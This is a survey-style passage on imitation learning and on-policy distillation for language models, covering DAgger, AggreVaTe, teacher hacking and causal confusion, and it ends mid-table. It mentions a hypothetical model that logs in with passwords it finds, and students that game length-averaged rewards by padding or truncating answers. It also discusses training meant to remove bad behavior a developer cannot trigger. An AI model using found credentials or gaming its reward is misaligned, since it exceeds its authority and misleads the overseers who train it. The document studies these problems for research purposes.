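The cloned student often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped from well before an obstacle, so its recordings had no examples of getting away from one at close range. DAgger's students got stuck too, but the planner then labeled those positions. The simplest version reached 2,980 units and the version that halved β each round reached 3,030, possibly because an occasional teacher action freed Mario and made the data more varied. With β lowered by a tenth each round, the student improved much more slowly, and its score was still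 rising after 20 rounds. DAgger beat SMILe and SEARN, another algorithm that mixes policies, at every setting tried.

The third test was handwriting recognition, on about 6,600 words. The student read each word from left to right, using the image of the current letter and its own guess for the previous one. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter as input, the equivalent of cloning, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger reached 85.5%. SMILe did significantly worse than DAgger, while SEARN at its best settings matched it. DAgger's gain is small, probably because only 26 of the 154 input features depend on earlier guesses, so a mistake changes little of what the student sees next.

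These results don't contradict Foster and colleagues' theorem about cloning. The theorem assumes that the student can represent the teacher, and a linear function of a few hundred pixels surely can't represent a human driver.

### AggreVaTe and the cost of a disagreement

DAgger does not distinguish harmless mistakes from disastrous ones, which matters when the student can't copy its teacher everywhere. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car on a road beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the teacher would just go straight, which is very easy to imitate. A student that drives off the cliff at once could therefore get a low imitation loss.

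AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) labels actions with costs. In each rollout, the current student acts until a random step t, then tries some action a in state s, and the teacher takes over until the end. Each rollout adds one example (s, t, a, Q) to the dataset, where Q is the total cost from step t onward. The next student trains on all the examples so far to choose actions with a low expected cost.

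Suppose one customer-service model differs from its teacher in 2% of states by wording its replies clumsily, with a penalty of 1 each time. Another differs in only 0.1% of states, by logging in with passwords it finds, with a penalty of 500 each time. The second model scores better under DAgger because its error rate is twenty times lower, but worse under AggreVaTe because its expected penalty is 0.5 per state, against 0.02 for the first.

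In the limit of many rounds, the student's total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most $T\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the average extra cost per state of the best available student's choices. The bound no longer includes the constant u, because the labels already include the consequences of a mistake.

But the costs assume that the teacher will finish the task, whereas in deployment the student has to finish it. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a short, narrow road between cliffs and a longer, safe one. If the teacher takes 10 minutes on the short road and 20 on the long one, the labels favor the short road, even if every available student would fall off it.

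AggreVaTe also uses rollouts less efficiently, getting one label from a 100-step rollout where DAgger gets 100. Ross and Bagnell suggest training a reasonable policy with DAgger first, then refining it with AggreVaTe. AggreVaTe also requires someone to measure how bad an outcome is, which is easy for a crash and hard for a misleading answer.

### Language agents that take turns with their teacher

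For a coding agent, an action is a whole turn, which includes some reasoning and a command to run. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* had the student start each task and the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, take over at a random turn within the first 30. The student then trained on the teacher's turns from rollouts whose final code passed the tests. It was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 39.0% of them after training on 961 of these rollouts and 961 ordinary teacher rollouts, compared with 36.0% after training on 3,000 ordinary ones. Adding more ordinary rollouts raised the score to 40.0%, but when training also included the student's own turns, the score fell to 31.8%, about where the student had started. This fits DAgger's rule that the student's actions should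 not serve as labels.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* stays closer to the 2011 algorithm. At each turn, the teacher acts with probability β and the student acts otherwise. The teacher writes a turn either way, and the student trains to reproduce it. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. The students trained on 2,338 tasks from the SWE-Gym collection and were tested on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would run in the paper's setup.

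| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behavior cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The paper calls the method in the fifth row "AggreVaTe-style", but the method takes only the handover from AggreVaTe and uses no costs. DAgger leads on-policy distillation by 18 tasks for the smaller student and 17 for the larger one, a modest but consistent margin. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative because reinforcement learning used only 293 training tasks.

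The students' own rollouts are better evidence that DAgger fixed the mismatch. On states the 4B student reached by itself, cloning first cut the KL divergence between student and teacher from about 0.27 to 0.10, but the divergence rose to 0.126 with more training. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

In this version, unlike the original, β never falls below 0.6. It starts at 1 and drops by 0.2 per round until it reaches that floor, so the teacher still takes most of the turns in the last of the five rounds. The chance that the student acts on ten consecutive turns is then 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. The student gets practice at brief departures from the teacher's path, but hardly any at the states it reaches after a long run on its own. The 2011 guarantee also doesn't apply, because β never approaches zero.

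Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, did lower β to zero. Their method mixes turns in the same way but trains with on-policy distillation. On three text-based benchmarks covering household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop), a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 19.9% success, compared with 16.1% for plain on-policy distillation. When β stayed fixed, the student's success rate fell as the teacher's share rose, from 16.1% at β = 0.25 to 14.8% at β = 0.75. Li and colleagues think that a student with constant help never learns to recover without it.

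The benefit may not be general. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) compared the same method with plain on-policy distillation in twelve combinations of teacher, student and benchmark. The method scored higher in six and lower in six.

A third approach has the teacher step in more often when the student diverges from it. In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimate the average divergence per token, s, on the turn the student proposes, and replace that turn with the teacher's with probability s/(1 + s). The probability is 20% at a divergence of 0.25 and 50% at a divergence of 1, so the teacher intervenes less as the student improves. On ScienceWorld, a 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 27.5%, compared with 17.1% for plain on-policy distillation and 16.2% for the fixed schedule of Li and colleagues.

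### What DAgger needs

DAgger needs a teacher that can label new states on demand, so a developer who has only recordings can't use it. Labeling can be awkward for people. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012), a student drone flew through a forest while a human pilot moved a joystick that no longer controlled it. The pilot couldn't feel the effect of a command, so the researchers added a line to the video that moved with the stick. The drone's sudden turns also surprised the pilot, which delayed the labels. A language model teacher doesn't have these problems. DAgger needs only the teacher's text, so it works even when the teacher's token probabilities are hidden.

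The teacher must also choose good actions in states it would never have entered. The Mario planner could work out a good move from anywhere, but a language model may be less reliable when it has to continue from someone else's mistake. As *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) points out, a teacher that can solve a problem from scratch may still be a poor guide to a student's half-finished attempt.

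Zhao and Yu tested this by having a 9-billion-parameter teacher take over from an untrained 4-billion-parameter student. They chose the turns, from the fifth onward, where the two models disagreed most, and ran eight takeovers from each. The teacher finished the task in 44.2% of takeovers on ALFWorld, where the student had succeeded from the same states 39.9% of the time. On WebShop the figures were 10.2% and 6.1%, and on ScienceWorld 27.5% and 18.6%. The teacher could therefore still help, but it failed in most takeovers, perhaps partly because few turns were left. (Its token-by-token scores in these states were a worse guide than its actions, a problem for on-policy distillation.)

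DAgger may also collect labels from an overseen teacher in states that the overseers never checked. If the teacher behaves badly in those states, the student learns to do the same.

Finally, the student has to visit the states it trains on, which can be dangerous in the real world. *DropoutDAgger* (2017) notes that the original algorithm lets the student act with probability 1 − β even when its action is highly unsafe. SafeDAgger, a variant described in *TubeDAgger* (2025), trains a second model to predict whether the student's action will be close to the teacher's, and lets the student act only when the model predicts that it will be. In *HG-DAgger* (2018), a person watches, takes over when the student enters an unsafe region, and keeps control until it is safe to hand back. This also lets the person demonstrate the recovery without interruption.

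Such precautions leave gaps in the data. The forest drone's training examples came only from a region its operators considered safe, whereas DAgger calls for examples from all the states the student visits. The guarantee still holds if the student can learn a policy that stays inside that region, but it doesn't cover a drone blown outside it by a gust of wind.

A coding agent can make its mistakes in a disposable copy of the software, which removes most of the danger. But the copy has to contain the situations that matter. The 2026 coding experiment used 2,560 rollouts in total, which would probably miss a situation that comes up once in 10,000 rollouts.

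## On-policy distillation of language models

On-policy distillation shares DAgger's main idea of querying the teacher on the student's own states. The teacher usually gives a probability for each token the student generated, rather than supplying the correct action, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

### One training step

Thinking Machines describes a simple version. Each step starts with a batch of prompts, 64 by default, and the student writes four answers to each. The teacher then computes, at every position in every answer, the probability that it would have given to the student's token. The text already exists, so this takes a single pass through the teacher, whereas writing the answer would take one pass per token. The reward for the token $y_t$ in state $s_t$ is

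$$r_t=\ln\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)-\ln\pi_S(y_t\mid s_t)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is +0.47. The update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely. The updated student then generates new answers for the next step.

Reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer, which doesn't show where the student went wrong. On-policy distillation gives a reward for every token. In one example, the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, when the right answer is zero because the ice cubes melt. The teacher penalized the tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

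### Forward and reverse KL

Averaged over the student's choices in a given state, −r is the KL divergence with the student's distribution first. Researchers call this the reverse KL, and call the version with the teacher's distribution first the forward KL:

$$\text{forward: }\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi_T(a\mid s)}{\pi_S(a\mid s)}\qquad \text{reverse: }\sum_a \pi_S(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi_S(a\mid s)}{\pi_T(a\mid s)}$$

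The two favor different students when no available student can match the teacher. Suppose that a car is heading for a tree, and that the teacher passes it on the left or the right equally often and almost never drives straight on. The developer can choose between two students:

| Policy | Left | Straight | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.95% | 0.1% | 49.95% | 0 | 0 |
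| Student that spreads its choices | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| Student that nearly always goes left | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that hits the tree a third of the time. It weights each action by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalizes a student that neglects the right-hand route but barely depends on what the student does where the teacher's probability is tiny. Reverse KL weights each action by the student's probability, so it heavily penalizes driving into the tree, but a student that drops the right-hand route completely has a reverse KL of only 0.69 nats. The penalty for dropping rarer behaviors is even smaller. If the teacher adds a warning in 1% of cases, a student that never adds it but otherwise matches the teacher has a reverse KL of only 0.01 nats.

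Reverse KL is common in language model distillation because small students often can't match their teachers, and a student that commits to one good answer is usually more useful than one that blends two. But it also makes the student's output less varied. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues also found that reverse KL gives unstable training signals where the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens, so they added forward KL in those states. With a 4-billion-parameter student, this raised the share of math problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by about five percentage points.

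Sampling also limits the method, because the reward acts only on tokens the student writes. If the student gives the right token a probability of one in a million, it will almost never write that token, so the teacher rarely gets to reward it. Penalizing the wrong token doesn't help much because, as Song and Zheng explain, this raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. Developers therefore usually begin with off-policy distillation, so that the student writes the right kind of text at least some of the time.

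### GKD and MiniLLM

Two papers from June 2023 brought on-policy distillation to language models. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), which lets the developer choose the source of the states separately from the measure of disagreement between student and teacher. A fraction λ of the training batches uses text generated by the student, and the rest use a fixed dataset. The loss can be forward KL, reverse KL or something in between.

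Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77 million to 800 million. On summarization, training the students entirely on their own text improved them 2.1 times as much as the standard methods did. The ratio was 1.7 on translation and 1.9 on arithmetic. The best measure of disagreement between teacher and student varied with the task, but several of the main results used forward KL. Forward KL was already the usual loss, so those gains came from changing the states.

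In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) minimized the reverse KL between complete answers. A token's reward then also includes the rewards of all the tokens after it, so the student learns to avoid tokens that lead to low rewards later. But long answers tended to accumulate low totals, so the student learned to output nothing. Gu and colleagues fixed this by averaging rewards over the answer's length. Small students also sometimes produced repeated phrases, which the teacher scored highly. Sampling each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student fixed this.

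Most later versions reward each token only for its own score, as in the training step described above. This ignores the token's effect on later states but makes the updates less noisy. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for an answer of length T, the worst-case bound on the variance of an update grows as T² with per-token rewards and as T⁴ when later rewards count too.

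### The Thinking Machines experiments

Thinking Machines first tested the method on math. The student, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition problems, after off-policy distillation on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using 77,000 prompts. Thinking Machines extrapolated the earlier trend and estimated that off-policy distillation would need about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. If that extrapolation holds, on-policy distillation needed about a ninth of the extra computation that off-policy distillation would have needed if the teacher's answers already existed, and about a thirtieth if the developer had to generate them.

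A comparison by the Qwen3 team inspired Thinking Machines' experiments with on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score on AIME'24 from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised the same model's score to 74.4% in 1,800. Distillation has an advantage here because it uses a teacher that has already been trained to solve the problems. Thinking Machines demonstrated this by training Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilling the result back into the original model, which matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps. Apparently, most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into finding a good strategy, and copying that strategy afterwards takes much less.

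The method spread quickly. Fu and colleagues list MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the 2026 models whose developers report using it or a close variant. They also cite DeepSeek-V4 for a version that compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

Thinking Machines also used on-policy distillation to repair a model. It trained Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well, on internal company documents. The model learned the documents but became worse at following instructions, and mixing in chat examples prevented only part of the damage. On-policy distillation then trained the mixed version on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as its teacher:

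| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| Mixed version after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

A developer could try to restore lost refusals the same way. But the table measures only instruction following, and its recovery is weak evidence that other trained behaviors recovered too.

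Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own saved answers, and the model's instruction following declined at every practical learning rate. Any finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first update changes the model slightly. The saved answers then no longer match what the model would write, and Thinking Machines suggests that errors build up from there as they do in ordinary off-policy training.

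This explanation is incomplete, since the saved answers should also pull the model back toward its original behavior. Sampling noise probably causes much of the degradation. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of whichever token is in the batch, even when the model's probabilities are already right. With on-policy distillation, the reward is zero wherever student and teacher agree, so training doesn't move a student that already matches its teacher.

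### Feedback on text the teacher would not write

Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable", on the grounds that a low value always means the teacher gives the student's behavior a high probability. But that probability depends on everything the student has already written. If the student has repeated a sentence ten times, a teacher that predicts text well will give an eleventh repetition a high probability. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) added repetitions to a student's text and found that sixteen of them lowered the KL divergence between student and teacher 63-fold. Inside such a loop, the rewards are close to zero, so training doesn't teach the student to leave it.

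Fu and colleagues found the same problem when they distilled the reasoning model OpenThinker3-7B into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The teacher kept giving high probability to the student's tokens after the student had started looping. The gap between the two models' probabilities also became more erratic later in the answers. At the first update, most tokens had negative rewards, so the few with positive rewards, which could be filler, had a large influence on the update.

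Another cause was that the two models sometimes split the same characters into different tokens, and the teacher then gave a low probability to text that it would have written itself. Excluding the affected tokens raised the student's average on five math benchmarks from 36.4% to 40.7%. Fu and colleagues' method, which compares the models on the teacher's most likely tokens instead of the single sampled token, reached 41.7% without this exclusion and 41.5% with it. Much of the trouble in this experiment therefore came from mismatched tokens and may have had little to do with unfamiliar states.

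Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) used a navigation task to isolate the effect of unfamiliar states in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* They trained a small network to move toward one target on a plane, then used it to teach another network that had learned to move toward a different target, 30 to 90 degrees away from the first. The wider the angle, the further the student's early rollouts strayed from the teacher's paths, where the teacher's feedback was less reliable. At 30 and 45 degrees, distillation worked whether or not a move's reward included the rewards for later moves. At 60 degrees and above, including them let unreliable feedback from late in the rollout corrupt the training of early moves, while training with per-step rewards remained stable.

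In a simple model where the noise in the teacher's feedback has a standard deviation proportional to the step number, the first step of a 50-step rollout accumulates 1² + 2² + … + 50² = 42,925 times as much noise variance as it would with per-step rewards. Counting later rewards, as Gu and colleagues do, is therefore best suited to a teacher that is reliable everywhere.

A stronger teacher can produce a worse student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four teachers on the same student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The strongest teacher was a 4-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning, but the student trained with it stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. A weaker teacher with 1.7 billion parameters, also trained with reinforcement learning, produced the best student. To explain this, Wang and colleagues compared the average rewards for the student's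 correct and incorrect answers. With the strongest teacher, the incorrect answers had the higher average.

A strong teacher isn't necessarily a bad one, though. In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning into a 4-billion-parameter student, and the student's average on seven math benchmarks rose from 21.8% to 40.7%. Wang and colleagues blame the mismatch between their strongest teacher's preferences and the answers the student wrote. If a program can mark the task's answers, a developer can use a little compute to check for this mismatch before training.

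The student can also exploit a reward averaged over the length of its answer. Suppose a wrong solution of 500 tokens has a total reward of −100, or −0.2 per token. Adding 1,500 filler tokens with zero reward raises the average to −0.05. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the average reward kept rising while accuracy fell. In another, the student learned to write a safe opening phrase and stop. Both failures resemble the repetitive and empty answers that Gu and colleagues saw in 2023.

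### Shorter, safer and guided rollouts

Per-token rewards are available before an answer is finished, so the simplest fix is to stop generating early. Zhang and colleagues trained on only the first 10% of the maximum answer length, or about 1,500 tokens. With one pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models, this cut training time from 29.7 hours to 5.3 and lowered the average math score from 54.8% to 53.3%. With another pair, the truncated version scored slightly higher, at 74.1% instead of 73.0%. Training only on late segments sometimes left the student worse than before training.

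Training on only the start of each rollout works in math because the start of a solution shows how the teacher reasons. It failed in a harder navigation task, where the student had to get around an obstacle partway through. Students trained on the first 10% or 20% of each rollout never succeeded, while those trained on the full rollout always did. Zhang and colleagues' other method starts with short rollouts and gradually lengthens them. It always succeeded at navigation, and on math it matched full-length training in about a third of the time or less. Truncation could be a poor choice for safety training if the important decisions come late in a task, as when an agent finds a password on its thirtieth turn.

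Other repairs limit the influence of a teacher that disagrees strongly. Wang and colleagues cap or compress extreme rewards, which stopped the student from exploiting length. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, keep a token's normal reward with probability $\min(\pi_T/\pi_S,\,1)$. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the normal reward applies only 10% of the time. Otherwise, the student trains on the teacher's most likely tokens with forward KL, so it learns what to write instead. A student trained this way, and also on continuing text that the teacher began, averaged 49.9% on three math benchmarks, compared with 46.8% for standard on-policy distillation. But as Song and Zheng point out, this kind of filter measures whether the two models agree, not whether the teacher is right.

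A developer can also steer the rollouts toward the teacher, much like the shared turns in the DAgger experiments with agents. *Trust-Region Behavior Blending for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) samples early rollouts from a mixture

$$q(a\mid s)\propto \pi_S(a\mid s)^{1-\beta}\,\pi_T(a\mid s)^{\beta}$$

and picks the largest β, up to 1, that keeps the KL divergence of q from the student below a limit ε. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAKI*, show how to sample from this mixture while overriding the student's own token as rarely as possible. The chance of an override is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, or 10% per token for ε = 0.02. Where an override happens, the student trains directly on the teacher's favorite token. Wei and colleagues then lower ε to zero, so that training finishes on states that the student reaches unaided.

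If a program can check whether answers are correct, a developer can discard misleading feedback from the teacher. Gan and colleagues drop a rollout when the teacher's total reward favors a wrong answer or opposes a right one. Their 4-billion-parameter student averaged 45.9% with this filter and 40.7% without it. No such program exists for checking whether an answer was honest, so the filter is hard to apply to much of what overseers check.

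The outcome of on-policy distillation also depends on the student's starting point. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examined a student's answers before training and found a few pathological ones that the teacher rated highly. Training amplified these answers until the student collapsed. Excluding them let the student recover, and starting with a student whose answer distribution was cleaner avoided the collapse.

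### Teacher hacking

Even a perfect copy of the teacher may fall short, because the teacher only approximates what the developer wants. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines teacher hacking as a process in which the student keeps getting closer to the teacher but further from the target the teacher approximates.

Normally nobody can measure the distance to that target. Tiapkin and colleagues made it measurable by using one language model, the oracle, as the target. They trained the teacher on the oracle's answers and then distilled the teacher into the student, using prompts from real datasets. When the student trained for many passes on a fixed set of teacher answers, it at first moved closer to both models, but later it kept approaching the teacher while moving away from the oracle. Ordinary distillation has no oracle, so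 the developer would see only that the student was getting closer to the teacher.

Teacher hacking did not occur when either the student or the teacher generated new training text for each batch. New text from the teacher is still off-policy, so the variety of the data prevented hacking in this setup, rather than the use of the student's own text. A wider range of prompts or a larger fixed dataset also helped. Tiapkin and colleagues also found that the student's distance from the teacher initially shrinks along a smooth power-law curve, and that hacking appears when training departs from that curve, which makes the departure a warning sign.

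For an overseen model, the oracle corresponds to the behavior the overseers wanted, and the teacher is the model their corrections produced. The experiment suggests that a developer who distills such a model should avoid many passes over a small set of saved answers. It doesn't show that fresh data is always enough, because the repetition loops arise in text the student has just written.

### States that no training prompt leads to

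On-policy distillation gives feedback only in states that the student reaches from the training prompts. The roughly 308,000 rollouts in Thinking Machines' math experiment would probably miss a state that comes up once in a million rollouts. More rollouts won't help if a state arises only from a kind of prompt that the training set lacks, such as a state involving a leaked password when the training set contains only math problems.

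Some of the repairs further reduce the range of states covered in training. Truncation leaves out late states, and steering leaves out states that only the unaided student would reach, at least until the steering ends. Fu and colleagues also block very unlikely tokens during training rollouts because the teacher's feedback is less informative after them. If the deployed model can still sample those tokens, it can reach states that were left out of training.

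Training can still change behavior well beyond the prompts it uses. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,120 answers to a single calculus problem over 20 steps, and the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME'24. But AIME is also math, and the teacher was a version of the same base model, which may have made its behavior easier to learn. Wang and colleagues found that with a fixed number of rollouts, one answer to each of many prompts worked better than many answers to fewer prompts. A developer who cares about how a model handles leaked passwords would do better to include them in the training prompts than to rely on good behavior carrying over from unrelated ones.

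## What the student does where it was taught nothing

In a state that no training example covered, the student's behavior depends on the weights it started with, on regularization (pressure during training to keep the weights small), and on which of the rules that fit the data is easiest to learn.

### A student with two weights

A tiny example shows how this works. The teacher takes two numbers, x and f, and outputs x + f. The number x varies from one training example to the next, but f is always 1. The student computes

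$$x + b\,f + c$$

and training adjusts the weights b and c. Since f = 1 in every example, the student fits the data perfectly whenever b + c = 1. One such student has b = 1 and c = 0, which is the teacher's rule. Another has b = 0 and c = 1, so it ignores f and always adds 1. For other values of f, a student with b + c = 1 is off by c(1 − f).

Developers often add a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights, here b² + c². Of the pairs that add up to 1, b = c = 0.5 has the lowest penalty. The student with those weights makes no mistakes on the training data, but it is wrong by 0.5 at f = 0 and by 1 at f = −1.

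Without a penalty, the starting weights determine the outcome. Because f is always 1, each step of gradient descent changes b and c by the same amount, so their difference stays fixed. A student that starts with both weights at 0 ends with both at 0.5. One that starts at b = 0.2 and c = −0.4 ends at b = 0.8 and c = 0.2, which is closer to the teacher's rule. A student that starts as an exact copy of the teacher stays correct everywhere.

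With the penalty, even the exact copy gradually loses the teacher's rule. Each step multiplies b − c by 1 − 2ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. If both are 0.01, the difference halves about every 3,500 steps, while the error on the training data stays close to zero. A single training example with f = 0 would largely prevent this, even though a million more with f = 1 would not, because the student could fit the f = 0 example only with c near 0.

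A neural network can fit its data in many ways, and training tends to find the simple ones first. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on pictures with up to three clues to the correct label: a photograph of an object, a picture of a piece of clothing next to it, and the position of a box of random pixels. When the box was a clue for both teacher and student, the student relied on it and ignored the rest, as its teacher did. In another condition, the student's training images included both the box and the clothing, but the teacher's had no clothing. The student also learned to use the clothing, which it can't have copied from the teacher.

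Wu and colleagues also trained the student to match how the teacher's output changes when the input changes slightly. This would solve the two-weight problem, because the teacher's output rises by 1 for each unit of f and the student's rises by b. On the images, this often helped but did not reliably pass on the teacher's way of classifying them.

### Causal confusion

A simple rule may also rely on a consequence of the teacher's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A student that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian is ahead.

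This rule can be very accurate on recorded data. Suppose the driver brakes once every 200 frames, for 20 frames at a time, and the light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. "Brake if the light is on" is then wrong only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, which is 1% of all frames. But when the student drives by itself, the light never comes on, so the student never brakes.

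De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the state in several standard tasks. In the video game Pong, for example, they showed the last move as a small number on the screen. Students that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do well, or never did well. In Pong, they had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations than students without the number, but scored fewer points.

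The paper also reproduces results from an earlier driving experiment in Grand Theft Auto V. A student that received the car's recent positions predicted the teacher better on held-out driving data (a score of 0.83 compared with 0.99, where lower is better). But the student without this history drove 86% farther and averaged 3.4 collisions instead of 6.5, although the number of collisions varied a lot.

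DAgger can correct this kind of mistake, because the teacher will label a frame "brake" when there is a pedestrian ahead and the light is off. De Haan and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer labels. They train one network to act on any subset of the state's variables, then choose a subset either by running the network with different subsets and comparing the rewards, or by asking the teacher about states where the subsets lead to different actions. On a simulated hopping robot, asking the teacher for a small number of labels matched what DAgger achieved with tens of thousands. On the Atari games, comparing rewards worked but asking the teacher didn't.

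*Feedback in Imitation Learning* attributes such failures to covariate shift that the student's own actions cause. The two explanations seem compatible, since the light misleads the student only once the student controls the brake. The problem persists, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases in robotics, including robots that link their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. So far, each case has needed either its own fix or expensive labels from the teacher.

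### How closely students match their teachers on ordinary inputs

The student with two weights matches its teacher whenever f = 1, but real students often fail to match their teachers even on ordinary inputs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues measured fidelity, which is how closely a student's answers match its teacher's, right or wrong. They distilled image classifiers into students with the same architecture, so a perfect copy was possible. Student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images when a small network classified handwritten digits, but on only 77% when a larger network classified photographs into 100 categories.

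The student in the second experiment didn't match its teacher even on the training images. The two agreed on 79% of them after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. So part of the problem was that training never found the weights that would have reproduced the teacher, although they existed.

Stanton and colleagues then started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. The students still disagreed substantially with the teacher when its weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, but reached nearly 100% agreement at 37.5% or more. Students that started from the weights the teacher had before its own training agreed with it no more often (77.1%) than those that started from random weights (77.2%). If language models behave similarly, a derived model whose starting weights are close to its finished teacher's is much more likely to copy it faithfully.

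More recent work has also found that students copy their teachers imperfectly. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students with the same architecture as their teachers never reached full agreement with them. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation improved language models' performance, but that how well a student performed was only weakly related to how closely it matched its teacher. A good benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a student has copied its teacher closely.

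Students also don't copy everything equally. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) compared distilled students with two controls, one trained without a teacher and one trained with a fake teacher that gave every answer the same probability. It measured agreement with the real teacher separately on inputs the teacher got right and inputs it got wrong.

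For a small language model that predicted the next character in Shakespeare, distillation raised agreement with the teacher by just over 2 percentage points where the teacher was right and by as much as 10 where it was wrong. Image and audio classifiers showed the same imbalance whenever they copied a meaningful amount from the teacher, though some copied almost nothing. In the Shakespeare task, making the student ten times as wide multiplied the gain in agreement by about 2.4 on the teacher's correct answers and by more than 5 on its errors.

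Some of this imbalance is expected. Where the teacher is right, a model trained without it is usually right too, so distillation can add less agreement. Errors differ more between models, so a student is unlikely to make the same ones as its teacher by chance. But distillation can therefore pass on mistakes that the teacher's overseers missed. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a specific error into one teacher, and its students copied it.

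### Training that fits two rules

A language model can also lose a rule it already followed, much as the copy of the teacher did in the two-weight example. *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible...*, a post by Xu, Westover, Hebbar and colleagues, describes experiments on what they call behavior-compatible training. Each experiment used two rules that call for the same behavior on the training prompts but different behavior on the test prompts. The model, usually the large open-weight Qwen3-235B, followed the first rule at the start. Xu and colleagues then trained it on behavior that fit both rules and checked which one it followed on the test prompts.

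Xu and colleagues took a model that already followed language tags at least 95% of the time and trained it on English answers written by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Every training prompt told the model to follow the language tag, and the tag always said English. When the researchers then tested it on prompts where the tag said Spanish, the trained model still answered in English. Both GPT-4o mini and the original model would have answered in Spanish, so the trained model had learned a behavior that neither of them had. Subliminal learning, in which a teacher's traits reach the student through unrelated data, therefore can't explain the result.

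The researchers wanted to know whether training could remove bad behavior that a developer is unable to trigger. If a model behaves well during training and badly elsewhere, the developer can train it only on its good behavior. If that training makes the model behave well everywhere, the developer doesn't need to find the bad behavior first. But the same process could remove a good rule, such as an instruction that matters only in an emergency.

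To measure how quickly a model switched rules, Xu and colleagues counted the training steps until the original behavior had fallen to 50% on the test prompts. They counted a switch only if the model also kept more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These are some of their results:

| Training prompts | Test prompts | Behavior on the test prompts |
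|---|---|---|
| Language tag says English | Tag says Spanish | Answers in English |
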